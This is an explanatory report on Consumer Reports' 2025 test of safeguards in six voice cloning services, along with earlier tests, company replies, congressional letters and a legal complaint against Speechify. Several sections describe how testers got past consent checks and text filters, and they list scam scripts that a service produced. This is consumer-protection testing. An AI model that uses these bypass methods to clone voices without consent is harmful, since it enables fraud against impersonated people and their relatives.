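# Consumer Reports' 2025 study of safeguards in commercial voice cloning products

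## Voice cloning services and their safeguards before 2025

Voice cloning uses a speech model to make new speech that sounds like a particular person, based on a sample of that person's voice. Companies offer it online, often free or for a few dollars a month, and using it takes no technical skill. In March 2025 the US nonprofit Consumer Reports, which tests and rates products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a study of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. Other testers had tried five of these products in 2024.

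### How voice cloning works

A voice cloning system is a text-to-speech system with one extra input, which specifies whose voice to produce. *Voice Cloning*, a survey of the field by Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), describes three stages in ordinary text-to-speech. A text-analysis stage works out how to pronounce the words, an acoustic model predicts features of the sound such as rhythm, pitch and timbre, and a vocoder turns those features into audio. In a cloning system, the extra input goes to the acoustic model.

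Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2018) introduced the classic design in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*. They trained a separate neural network, the speaker encoder, on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 English speakers. The encoder reduces any clip to a vector, a list of 256 numbers that describes the speaker's voice. Training pushed the vectors for two clips of the same speaker close together and the vectors for different speakers far apart, regardless of the words spoken. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b of length 1, this is the sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₂₅₆b₂₅₆, which equals 1 when the vectors are identical and falls as they diverge.

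To clone a new voice, the system runs about five seconds of the person's speech through the encoder and feeds the resulting vector to the acoustic model at every step, along with the text. The acoustic model produces a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and the vocoder converts it into audio. This requires no retraining and no transcript of the clip. The likeness was still rough in 2018, when listeners rated how similar clones sounded to the real speakers on a scale of 1 to 5. For speakers absent from the training data, clones averaged 3.28 on the cleaner of two datasets, compared with 4.67 for pairs of real recordings of the same person.

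Later systems use the sample in other ways. Microsoft's VALL-E models convert the sample into a sequence of codes and then continue the sequence, much as a language model continues a text. OpenAI's Voice Engine starts with random noise and refines it step by step towards the way the sampled speaker would say the words, according to the company's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). Quality rose quickly. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported parity with human recordings on both datasets that Google had used in 2018.

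These systems need very little audio. The first VALL-E worked from three seconds, and Voice Engine takes 15. Google's Gemini 3.8 TTS, released in September 2026, clones a voice from 30 seconds after a consent check (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). Some systems retrain on the target speaker, and Azzuni and El Saddik put the practical upper limit for those at five minutes of audio. A short video on social media is enough to start with, though a longer and cleaner sample gives a better clone.

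Most of the uses that companies advertise are harmless. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Consumer Reports' director of technology policy, lists audio editing, film dubbing and narration. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) adds translation that keeps the speaker's own voice, and speech for people who cannot talk. In one case, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor. They took the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project, so a rule requiring a new recording from every speaker would have excluded her.

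### Hosted services and open-weight models

A voice cloning company's options for limiting misuse depend on where its model runs. A hosted, or closed, service runs the model on the company's own computers, and the customer uploads a voice sample and some text and gets audio back. Because every request passes through its systems, the company can check the sample before making a clone, refuse a particular sentence, record who asked for what, and later close the customer's account. Senator Margaret Hassan (2026), ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, could therefore ask ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams and when it reports them to law enforcement.

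With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with a suitable computer can download and run them. The developer doesn't see the voice sample or the text. It can attach a license that forbids impersonation and supply code that marks the output as generated, but a user who controls the code can delete that step. The developer also can't recall copies already downloaded, so its main decision is whether to publish at all. If another firm puts the model behind a website, that firm has the same control as any other host.

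Proof News' June 2024 investigation, *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*, described a free tool called VoCloner whose short terms of service specified noncommercial use but did not require consent. Its maker, Coqui AI, did not answer the reporters' questions and appeared to be shutting down.

### The kinds of safeguard

Safeguards apply at different stages, from sign-up to when someone hears the clip. The first is customer identification, in which the company collects details, such as a payment card, that would let it trace a clip to a person. Brookman called this a basic know-your-customer practice. Requiring a card can deter misuse and help later investigations, though it does not stop anyone from making a clone and is less effective on both counts if the card is stolen.

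When a user uploads a sample, many services ask for self-attestation, a box or statement declaring that the user has the right to clone the voice. Proof News found that Lovo's 2024 version had users declare that they held the rights or permissions needed to copy the voice and would not use the result for anything unlawful or deceitful. Lovo also provided an optional form for the speaker's contact details. Self-attestation may remind honest customers of the rules, but a scammer can simply tick the box.

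A consent check is a technical step meant to confirm that the speaker agreed to be cloned. In 2024, Descript and the video-editing service Veed made users read a script aloud, then used transcription software to confirm that the words matched. This blocks clips taken from the internet, because a stranger's online videos will not contain the script. Proof News got past the check by having a different cloning tool read the script into the microphone. OpenAI now has a stricter check that also requires the consent recording and the voice sample to come from the same person. This stops users from reading the script in their own voice and then uploading someone else's. A good clone might still pass, because it is made to match the speaker's voice. Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, avoided the problem in 2024 by handling each request itself and requiring a signed agreement.

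Some services also keep a blocked list of public figures and refuse samples that sound too much like anyone on it. ElevenLabs' list of "no-go voices" covered only candidates in US and UK presidential or prime ministerial elections when Proof News asked about it. Even a far longer list would leave out private people, and they are the ones impersonated in the "grandparent scam", where a caller poses as a relative in trouble.

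Text filters apply after the clone exists, when the user types what it should say. They reject sexual content and phrases common in fraud, but scam scripts can be quite ordinary. A Consumer Reports member in Florida told the organization about a call in which a voice just like a grandson's said, "Gramie, I've been in an accident." A filter strict enough to block that sentence would also block a good deal of fiction and narration.

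The last safeguards work on the finished audio. A watermark is an inaudible signal that the company adds to generated audio so that software can later recognize it. A detection tool lets outsiders upload a clip to check whether the company's product made it. ElevenLabs was the only publicly accessible service in the Proof News investigation to offer a detection tool, and its tool assigned 98% certainty to a clip that the reporters had made with ElevenLabs. Such tools help investigators and journalists after the fact, but they do little for someone who is still on the phone, and a company's own detector will not identify a clip from a rival's product.

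### The Biden robocall and the systems held back

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. A political consultant and a magician made the clone using ElevenLabs, according to Brookman, who cited an analysis by the audio-security company Pindrop. The consultant later faced a $6 million fine from the US Federal Communications Commission.

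In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft were keeping their voice cloning systems from the public. OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 but used it in its products only for preset voices made from recordings of professional actors. In March 2024 the company announced that a small group of trusted partners was testing custom voices and that it would not release the feature widely, because of the potential for misuse. The partners had to obtain explicit consent from each speaker and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the output and monitored how the partners used it. Three months later, Microsoft's researchers described VALL-E 2 as "purely a research project", with no plans for a product or wider access.

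OpenAI has since partly relaxed its position. According to its developer guide, the company now offers cloning from recordings to "eligible customers", who must go through the sales team, supply a consent recording and keep to a limit of 20 such voices per organization. Microsoft's commercial speech service also builds synthetic versions of real voices, and Microsoft's instructions require a recording in which the speaker gives their name and acknowledges the use. It is unclear whether VALL-E 2 itself was ever used in a product.

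### Two tests in 2024

The first large test of voice cloning services already on sale concerned elections. *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested the six most popular tools by web traffic in May 2024. The group's researchers cut publicly available video of eight politicians from the US, the UK and the EU into samples of about two minutes each. They then asked each tool for five false statements in each voice, including a warning to stay home because of bomb threats at polling stations. This made 240 attempts, 40 per tool. An attempt counted as a safety failure if at least two researchers agreed that the clip could mislead people.

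| Tool | Convincing clip | Blocked | Unconvincing clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| All six | 193 (80%) | 25 (10%) | 22 (9%) |

The 80% figure depends heavily on the choice of voices and methods. ElevenLabs blocked all 25 attempts to imitate the five American and British politicians but allowed those imitating the three from the EU. With a different mix of politicians, its result could have ranged from blocking every attempt to blocking none. Speechify's 40 failures likewise all reflect the same missing check.

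More than half of the failures, 99 of the 193, came from Descript, Invideo AI and Veed, the three tools with a consent check. The researchers got around it much as Proof News would a month later, by generating the required statement with another cloning tool. Public recordings alone would not have been enough to pass the check. A strict service's check could therefore be defeated by using a more permissive service. Text filtering also failed. Invideo AI at first refused to produce the bomb-threat statement for two of the politicians, but produced it when the researchers entered the same prompt again.

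Proof News looked at consent more generally but reported no failure rate. Its reporters tried to clone an identifiable person's voice on eight services (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo, Veed, VoCloner, Descript and Respeecher) and noted any obstacles. Only Respeecher seemed to verify that it had permission. ElevenLabs, PlayHT and Lovo relied on users to attest that they had permission, though ElevenLabs said that its $99-a-month plan, unlike the $5 plan the reporters used, included a voice verification step. The limits on free accounts were commercial, and some would not stop a scammer. For example, Speechify's cap of 1,000 characters at a time still allows roughly a minute of speech.

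Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, objected that using a second tool to bypass the consent check was unrealistic, since anyone who could do so already had the clone they wanted. The objection has some force. The bypass shows that a consent check can fail, but it adds little harm unless Veed makes a better clone or offers something else the other tool lacks. His argument also implies that the harm has already happened at a service with weaker checks, so he called on other companies to tighten theirs.

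Of the six products that Consumer Reports later tested, four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Descript) had appeared in both of these studies, Lovo had appeared only in the Proof News study, and Resemble AI had appeared in neither.

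## The Consumer Reports test of six products

Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, wrote the study, which the organization published on March 10, 2025. Her study was about cloning the voice of someone who isn't famous but has some recorded speech online, whereas the 2024 election test had used politicians' voices.

### How Consumer Reports ran the test

Brookman explained in the Senate testimony that Consumer Reports picked companies that offered free or low-cost cloning and differed in how they guarded against misuse. For each product, researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio. They noted what the company asked for, including contact details, payment and any technical proof of the speaker's consent. Whether the employee had actually consented did not affect the outcome, because a service that relies on self-attestation cannot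 verify consent.

For the rest of the study, Consumer Reports read the companies' privacy policies and, in November 2024, sent them questions about their use of customers' data, their security and their methods of preventing unauthorized clones. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, a question-and-answer guide that summarizes the study, the points of interest were whether a company used customers' recordings to improve its models, whether it shared them with outsiders, and whether customers could have them deleted.

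The cloning attempts are stronger evidence than the questionnaire answers, because a successful clone proves that the product allowed it that day, while an answer only shows what the company says about itself.

### What each product required

The prices in the table are those NBC Miami reported, and the account requirements come from Brookman's testimony. Brookman said that four of the products asked for only a name, an email address or both. The "payment" entries for the other two are inferred from their fees.

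| Product | Price of a clone | Customer details | Consent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $5 | Payment | None (self-attestation) | Clone made easily |
| Speechify | Free | Name, email or both | None (self-attestation) | Clone made easily |
| PlayHT | Free | Name, email or both | None (self-attestation) | Clone made easily |
| Lovo | Free | Name, email or both | None (self-attestation) | Clone made easily |
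| Descript | Free | Name, email or both | Recorded consent statement | Check could be defeated |
| Resemble AI | $1 | Payment | Live recording for a first clone | Check defeated, but weak clone |

Four of the six products (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had no technical consent check. A slightly different four (Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo and Descript) were free and asked for almost no identification. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) gives the two figures one after the other, so a reader could easily assume they refer to the same four companies.

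Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo neither verified the speaker's consent nor charged a fee. Their customers could clone a stranger's voice after ticking a box, and the company would have only an email address, which might not identify them. ElevenLabs did no more to verify consent, but it took a payment that investigators could trace. Descript made it harder to clone a stranger's voice, but it charged no fee and knew little about anyone who managed to do it. Only Resemble AI had both a consent check and a fee.

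Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* remarked that $5 is not much of a barrier. The price is clearly little deterrent when a single successful call can bring in thousands of dollars. The fee matters more as a way to identify users, and Resemble AI's $1 does that as well as ElevenLabs' $5.

Consumer Reports also reported that voice cloning is marketed for pranks. This fits poorly with a box in which customers declare that they have the right to use a voice, because a prank call usually works only if someone doesn't know about it, often the person whose voice is cloned.

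Descript's consent statement had the weakness that both 2024 tests had exposed, and Consumer Reports noted that it could be defeated. Accounts of Resemble AI's check differ. Brookman said that Resemble AI, like Descript, made customers speak a specific phrase. NBC Miami and IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) instead say that customers had to record the audio live rather than upload a file, a rule that IT Brew says applied to the first clone. Both accounts could be accurate if customers had to read a set phrase into a microphone. A set phrase is the stronger requirement because the company can check the recording against it.

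The testers got past Resemble AI's rule, but according to IT Brew they noted that the method did not produce a "compelling" impersonation. If the workaround made the likeness worse, the rule still offered some protection. Brookman described the audio from the services with few protections as realistic. These are the researchers' impressions, not scores from a panel of listeners. A clone that sounds poor to a researcher listening closely might still fool a frightened relative during a short phone call.

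The privacy policies varied widely. Some companies reserved the right to train models on customers' voice data or to share it with third parties. In their answers to Consumer Reports, some companies described practices that were more protective than their policies, but customers agree only to the policy, and a company can change an unwritten practice without telling anyone. When a voice is cloned without permission, the person recorded may never have heard of the company and would not know to ask it to delete the recording.

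### Four failures or five

Consumer Reports found that four companies failed to take basic steps. NBC Miami reported that five of the six products, those from the four companies plus Resemble AI, had safeguards that were easy to bypass. Biometric Update repeated the figure of five, while IT Brew reported four.

The two counts measure different things. Consumer Reports asked whether a company had any technical means of confirming consent, and Resemble AI did. NBC Miami also considered how well the check worked when testers tried to get around it. Resemble AI's failed easily, while Descript's was "somewhat effective". Under an even stricter standard, where a check fails if anyone can defeat it at all, the count would be six.

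Four is the fairer number for judging how the companies behaved, because it separates those that tried to verify consent from those that did not. Five is more informative about what a scammer could have done in early 2025, though it treats Resemble AI's unconvincing clone as equal to the convincing ones.

### What the companies said

ElevenLabs gave the most detailed of the widely reported replies. It listed customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" and its no-go list, which by then blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. It also said it was adding provenance data to its audio under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group.

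The no-go list covered only election candidates in 2024 and had evidently grown since then. That year's election test is good evidence that the list worked for the people on it. However, it did not stop Consumer Reports from cloning an employee's voice, and it would not protect other private individuals, such as somebody's grandson.

ElevenLabs' voice CAPTCHA deserves less credit in this case. Its name suggests a spoken test of whether the customer is the person in the sample, which would be a real consent check, but the researchers encountered no such technical check when they made their clone. ElevenLabs may have reserved it for more expensive plans, as it did with voice verification in 2024. If so, the safeguard did not apply to the cheap clones that a scammer would be most likely to buy.

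Unlike a watermark, provenance data is a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin that the company attaches to the file. Software can use the signature to confirm who issued the record and that nobody has altered it. This helps only people who receive the original file, which targets of phone scams never get.

Resemble AI told NBC News that it recognized the potential for misuse and had "implemented robust safeguards" against impersonation. The testers had just bypassed one of those safeguards, although the company can say in partial defense that the resulting clone was weak. BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You* reports that some companies pointed to watermarks or to a database of deepfakes. Some companies did not answer Consumer Reports' questions. Gradient Flow lists this among the study's limitations but does not name the companies.

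ElevenLabs' reply does expose a weakness in the headline result. A reader who knows only that four companies failed would assume that all four were equally careless. ElevenLabs failed on consent, as Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo did, but it also took payment, blocked many public figures and had offered a public detection tool since at least 2024.

### The recommendations

After consulting computer scientists and experts in digital media forensics, Consumer Reports drew up its recommendations, two of which had priority. In a later summary of its Senate testimony, it gave two examples of "the most basic precautions": having users read a script indicating consent, and collecting identifying information about customers.

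The full version of the first recommendation asks for audio of a *unique* script, which requires a new recording each time. If every customer read the same sentence, one recording of it could be reused. For identification, Consumer Reports wanted credit card details as well as names and email addresses.

The other recommendations to companies concern what happens around and after the making of a clone:

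- Watermark all generated audio, and update the method as research improves.
- Provide a tool that detects audio from the company's own products.
- Detect and block unauthorized clones of celebrities, politicians and other influential people.
- Automatically refuse phrases common in scams, along with sexual and other harmful content.
- Consider supervising the cloning instead of offering a do-it-yourself product, and settle by contract who is liable for misuse.

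The last of these recommendations would change the business most. Respeecher already worked that way, but its customers were studios that could wait. A company that gives free clones to anyone with an email address could hardly have its staff review each one. Consumer Reports asked companies only to consider the recommendation.

Gradient Flow summarizes a separate group of recommendations on data and security. Companies should collect no more data than they need, let customers choose not to have it kept, and not reuse customers' voices. They should train models only on speech from people who consented, and run programs through which outsiders can report security flaws. Some of these recommendations conflict with the advice on identifying customers, because a company that promises to retain nothing can't trace a suspicious clip to a customer. It has to keep some record of who made what, though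 it could delete the voice samples and keep account and payment records.

Consumer Reports put consent checks first, even though both of the checks in its sample could be defeated, because it considered imperfect safeguards better than none. Gedye claimed only that companies have techniques to make unauthorized cloning "a bit harder", and the results support that. Cloning a voice with Speechify took only a recording and a ticked box, whereas Descript's check required the user to have a second cloning tool, and Resemble AI's left the testers with a clone that they did not find convincing. The study has no data on how many would-be scammers such obstacles deter.

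Visar Berisha of Arizona State University told IT Brew that the main burden of protection would eventually fall on individual consumers rather than companies, because there seemed to be little appetite for new policy. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted regulators to act and thought that videoconferencing companies should help protect people during calls. Consumer Reports argued that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law.

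### Sample, timing and actual fraud

Consumer Reports chose the six products for their variety, so "four of six" is not an estimate of the share across the market. Even if the six had been drawn at random, the standard exact method would give a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 96% for that share.

The small number of attempts limits some findings more than others. One attempt is enough to establish that a product only asks every customer to tick a box. When a tester defeats a check, one success proves that the check can fail, but not how often. Because the voice belonged to an employee, the attempts could not show how well any company blocked cloning of public figures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested only politicians' voices. ElevenLabs did much better in that test than in the Consumer Reports test, at least partly because of the choice of voices.

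Consumer Reports also did not test whether a company would catch misuse once the clone existed, so the results do not show any differences between the companies in filtering, monitoring and cooperation with the police. It could have entered the script of a typical scam call to see whether the service refused it or closed the account. The omission could have disadvantaged ElevenLabs most, because it claimed the most safeguards against such misuse, though a test might equally have found that they did not work.

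The results also describe the products only as they were when tested. ElevenLabs began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its audio in June 2026, according to Sood (2026). Speechify seems to have changed less. In a July 2026 complaint, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) alleged that it still relied on little more than a self-attestation box.

The study measured how easily someone could make a voice clone but not how often scammers use one, which is its largest gap. Americans reported more than 845,000 imposter scams in 2024, but Axios noted that the Federal Trade Commission has no specific figures for those involving cloned voices. In a 2023 survey of 7,000 people by the security company McAfee, cited by IT Brew, 25% said they had experienced an AI voice cloning scam or knew someone who had, though respondents to such a survey are guessing whether a call used a cloned voice.

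Consumer Reports asked its members about impersonation calls in February 2024. One member in Massachusetts, with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence, fell for a caller who sounded very much like a nephew and knew family details. Another in New York went to the bank for $5,000 and was so sure of the grandson's voice that they refused to believe the teller who called it a scam. These accounts are good evidence that the calls are persuasive but weaker evidence of cloning, because grandparent scams predate the technology and worked with human impersonators. BGR reports that Consumer Reports cited a Berkeley study in which people detected fake voices only 60% of the time. Victims may therefore mistake a human impersonator for a clone, or the reverse, and none of the members Brookman quoted could name the product, if any, that had made the voice.

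## What companies, lawmakers and later testers did

Consumer Reports took its results to Congress in Senate testimony on May 21, 2025. Brookman repeated the organization's long-standing request that Congress give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, better tools for pursuing wrongdoers, including more funding. Consumer Reports then took its results to the FTC, delivering a petition with more than 75,000 signatures in August 2025. Biometric Update covered the delivery in *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud*.

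Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* explains that the petition asked the FTC to investigate companies that facilitate voice cloning scams, using Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The petition also asked the FTC to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals, which the agency had proposed in February 2024 as an extension of its ban on impersonating governments and businesses. The proposal also covered firms that supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that impostors will use them. Such a rule would have given the FTC a more direct way to act against voice cloning companies than Section 5 does. Work on it had evidently stopped by August 2025, and the FTC does not appear to have finished the rule since.

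### Senator Hassan's letters

On April 16, 2026, Senator Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). Consumer Reports had tested the first three, and Veed had been in both 2024 tests. Hassan cited the Consumer Reports study and turned several of its recommendations into questions. She asked whether each company required a unique script, blocked phrases common in scams, watermarked its audio and specified in its contracts who was liable for misuse.

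In her most useful questions, she asked for numbers that the Consumer Reports study could not supply. Her letters, which the Joint Economic Committee published, asked how many attempts at nonconsensual cloning each company had detected, and how many of those it caught only after the clone had been made. She also asked ElevenLabs to estimate the success rate of its no-go list. The answers would need careful reading, because a company that relies on self-attestation has little means of telling an unauthorized clone from an authorized one, and a low count could simply mean that it wasn't looking.

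Hassan also raised two problems that a consent check would not solve. One is the libraries of ready-made voices, which copy nobody in particular, so there is no one whose consent a company could check. ElevenLabs advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", which would suit a romance scammer. The other is live conversion, in which software changes a caller's voice during the conversation. The scammer speaks instead of typing, so a filter on typed text can't help. Hassan cited a September 2025 study by the security firm NCC Group, whose researchers found that people with limited skills and money could do this.

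In Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, an ElevenLabs spokesperson described "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on celebrity voices and automated and human review, but gave no figures. Lovo, Speechify and Veed did not immediately comment, and Axios noted that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing. None appears to have published its answers to the letters.

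The committee's Democrats released a report on scams in October 2026. Hassan discussed it in Marketplace's *Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?* (2026) and said the private sector had a "spotty record", but her examples were banks and social media platforms rather than voice cloning companies. By then she was promoting a bill with Senator Rick Scott to centralize how scams are reported to the federal government.

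### A retest of Speechify

The most detailed follow-up to the Consumer Reports test covered one product. On July 27, 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, announced a complaint against Speechify to the FTC and state attorneys general. Students at UCLA Law School's Information Policy Lab prepared the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which includes the results of their own tests.

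The testers opened free and paid accounts on Speechify's reading app and on Speechify Studio, its product for making voice-overs. They tried to clone the voices of one private person and one public figure who had not licensed a voice to the company. Studio prompted users for 5 to 60 seconds of audio and displayed a script to read aloud, which looks like the consent check that Consumer Reports had recommended. But when the testers played a recording of someone saying something else, Studio accepted it. They could also skip the script by uploading a file. After that, they only had to tick a box and type a name, which could be anyone's.

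Consumer Reports had found only the checkbox. Speechify may have added the script later, or Consumer Reports' testers may not have seen it because they uploaded a file.

The testers then entered the text of known scams, something Consumer Reports had not done with any of its six products. The scripts included:

- a call about a suspended postal delivery, asking for card details to pay a $1.45 fee
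- a boss stuck in a confidential meeting who needs five $100 gift cards
- a tax official offering a way to avoid criminal charges
- a grandchild in a police station who needs $5,000 for bail and begs the grandmother not to tell the parents.

Speechify produced all of them, in both ready-made and cloned voices, without a warning. The testers also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used it to deliver the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall. Two years after Speechify failed to block any politician's voice in the election test, it still did not block Biden's.

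The Consumer Federation wanted regulators to act against Speechify, and it did not try the same scripts on a competitor or report how many attempts it made. But its main findings don't depend on how often its attempts succeeded. If Studio accepts a recording of the wrong words, either it doesn't compare the recording with the script or the comparison doesn't work. The bail script is also a fairer test of a filter than one ordinary sentence about an accident, because it combines an arrest, an urgent wire transfer and a plea for secrecy.

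The evidence on customer identification is less clear. Cloning was free when Consumer Reports tested Speechify, but by 2026 Speechify listed it as a feature of a $19-a-month Studio plan, and the Consumer Federation alleged that customers had to pay for a full year at once. That would leave a payment record, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation that scammers could use Speechify without leaving a trail. But the testers also found that a voice cloned in Studio worked in the free reading app. It is unclear from the complaint whether a customer can also make the clone without paying, which would leave no payment record.

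### What has changed at the six companies

Speechify does not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint, and neither the FTC nor any state attorney general appears to have announced action on it. But seventeen days after the filing, Speechify announced that it was ending unverified cloning through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models.

Speechify's API customers could previously send only the speaker's name and email address as proof of consent. *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the company's new system, in which Speechify issues a phrase that works only once and soon expires. The speaker records the phrase, and Speechify checks that the recording matches both the phrase and the voice being cloned. The company switched off the old method for everyone on September 23, 2026. It usually gives customers 12 months to adapt to such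 a change but allowed much less time here because it considered unchecked cloning a "safety liability".

Speechify's new system uses the unique script that Consumer Reports had asked for. It also compares speakers, as OpenAI's does, and has the same weakness against good clones. Clones that customers made under the old system still work. Speechify has also stopped collecting the speaker's email address, which it could have used to ask whether that person had agreed to the cloning.

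The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, though Speechify did not mention the complaint and may have begun the work earlier. It is also unclear whether the change fixed the product the students tested. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes enforcement "at the API", but the students tested Studio, the website that a scammer without programming skills would be more likely to use.

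In its log of API updates, Speechify (2026) said it had opened a public tool for detecting its watermark because California's AI Transparency Act requires one. The company also began refusing to make clones in some jurisdictions, which it did not name. It judges location by the server that sends the request, so a business could still serve customers in a blocked jurisdiction by using a server elsewhere.

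Changes at the other five companies have been less visible or had little to do with consent. ElevenLabs added a watermark in June 2026, but ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' terms, reports that ElevenLabs' policy still makes users responsible for obtaining consent and does not specify how the company confirms it. Lovo was still advertising voice cloning in January 2026, when Hassan's office checked its website. Meta bought PlayAI, the company behind PlayHT, in July 2025. Resemble AI has released open-weight models alongside its hosted service. Neither Hassan nor the Consumer Federation examined Resemble AI or Descript, the two companies that had consent checks in 2025.

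### Is weak consent checking unfair?

A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Consumer Federation of America applied this test separately to Speechify's sign-up process, consent box and paywalls.

The argument is strongest on whether people can avoid the harm. Customers can read a company's terms and choose another company, but the person whose voice is cloned and the relative who answers the phone have little control over how Speechify verifies consent.

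Injury is harder to prove. The Consumer Federation cited national losses from all imposter scams and did not trace any fraud to a Speechify clone. Because the test includes *likely* injury, regulators would not necessarily need to identify a victim, but they would have to show that this product appreciably increases the risk. Speechify could reply that any loss depends on a criminal's independent decision to misuse its software.

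Voice cloning has real value, but the Consumer Federation objected only to cloning without verification, so what matters is the burden of adding a check. It argued that suitable methods were cheap and widely available. Speechify's conduct has since strengthened this argument, because a company that can verify consent for API customers would struggle to call verification impractical in Studio. A strict rule would still need an exception for people who can no longer speak.

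The deception claim concerns what Speechify implies to its customers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The Consumer Federation argued that people who see a script to read will assume Speechify verifies the reading, and will trust the product more as a result.

This claim is stronger in one respect, because it depends on Speechify's own conduct rather than a scammer's, but it has two weaknesses. First, services also use scripts to get a clean sample with a good range of sounds, so Speechify could deny that the prompt promised any verification. The option to upload a file instead of reading the script supports that argument. Second, it is hard to identify anyone who was misled by the prompt and harmed as a result. The scammer knows that the script verifies nothing, and the person being impersonated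 never sees it. An honest customer might care, but the Consumer Federation offered no evidence that any had bought a subscription because of the script.

Speechify's best defense is probably that its general-purpose tool has many lawful uses and that the people who misuse it are the ones breaking the law. The FTC has recently moved toward this view. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service accused of helping customers produce fake reviews, and narrowed its approach to "means and instrumentalities" liability, the theory that a company breaks the law by supplying others with the means to deceive. In Senate testimony titled *The AI Deception Machine*, the Consumer Federation's director of AI cited the decision as an example of deregulation (Winters, 2026). The decision makes an FTC case against Speechify less likely, whatever the merits of the complaint.

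Speechify's marketing weakens this defense. The Consumer Federation quoted its promise that customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and its suggestion that they sample a loved one's voice. It also found blog posts promoting celebrity voices for pranks. Speechify had reason to know about the problem, because Consumer Reports had sent it questions in 2024, which it did not answer, and then published the results. State attorneys general can bring cases under their own consumer protection laws and need not follow the FTC's current enforcement priorities.

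### Immunity under Section 230

Speechify might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The immunity does not cover content the service helped create or develop.

The Consumer Federation's main answer was that Speechify creates the audio. A user supplies a short voice sample and some text, and Speechify's model produces new speech, whereas in the classic Section 230 cases a website displayed a post that a user had written. The complaint relies on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a federal appeals court denied immunity to a website that had required users to state discriminatory housing preferences. The court asked whether the service had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

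The better view seems to be that that test counts against Speechify, because its software produces the likeness of the voice, which is much of what deceives people in an impersonation. This distinguishes voice cloning from an ordinary word processor used to write a scam letter. Speechify could argue that the test favors it, since the customer chooses both the victim's voice and the lie.

The Consumer Federation's second answer was that its claims concern product design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The comparison is imperfect because a cloned voice does harm through the message it delivers, while the danger in *Lemmon* did not depend on what any message said. But a company that makes a clone without verifying consent does so before there is any message, which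 brings that part of the complaint closer to *Lemmon*. Both precedents come from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, and federal courts in Florida, where Speechify is based, could decide differently.

### State laws, federal bills and the Lovo lawsuit

The Consumer Federation also asked Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Washington to act under their laws against unauthorized digital likenesses. These laws apply more readily to scammers than to toolmakers. Washington's, for example, applies to someone who knowingly distributes a forged likeness with intent to defraud, harass or pursue another unlawful purpose, and Speechify's customers place the calls. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers anyone who makes a person's voice available while knowing that the use is unauthorized. It also covers toolmakers directly, but only if the tool's primary purpose or function is to produce unauthorized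 likenesses, which a service with many legitimate customers could dispute.

The state claims are more promising where Speechify itself supplied the voice. Its blog advertised a "Barack Obama voice simulator", which appeared in the app as "Mr. President". The Consumer Federation found no sign of consent or a license, though a private agreement could exist.

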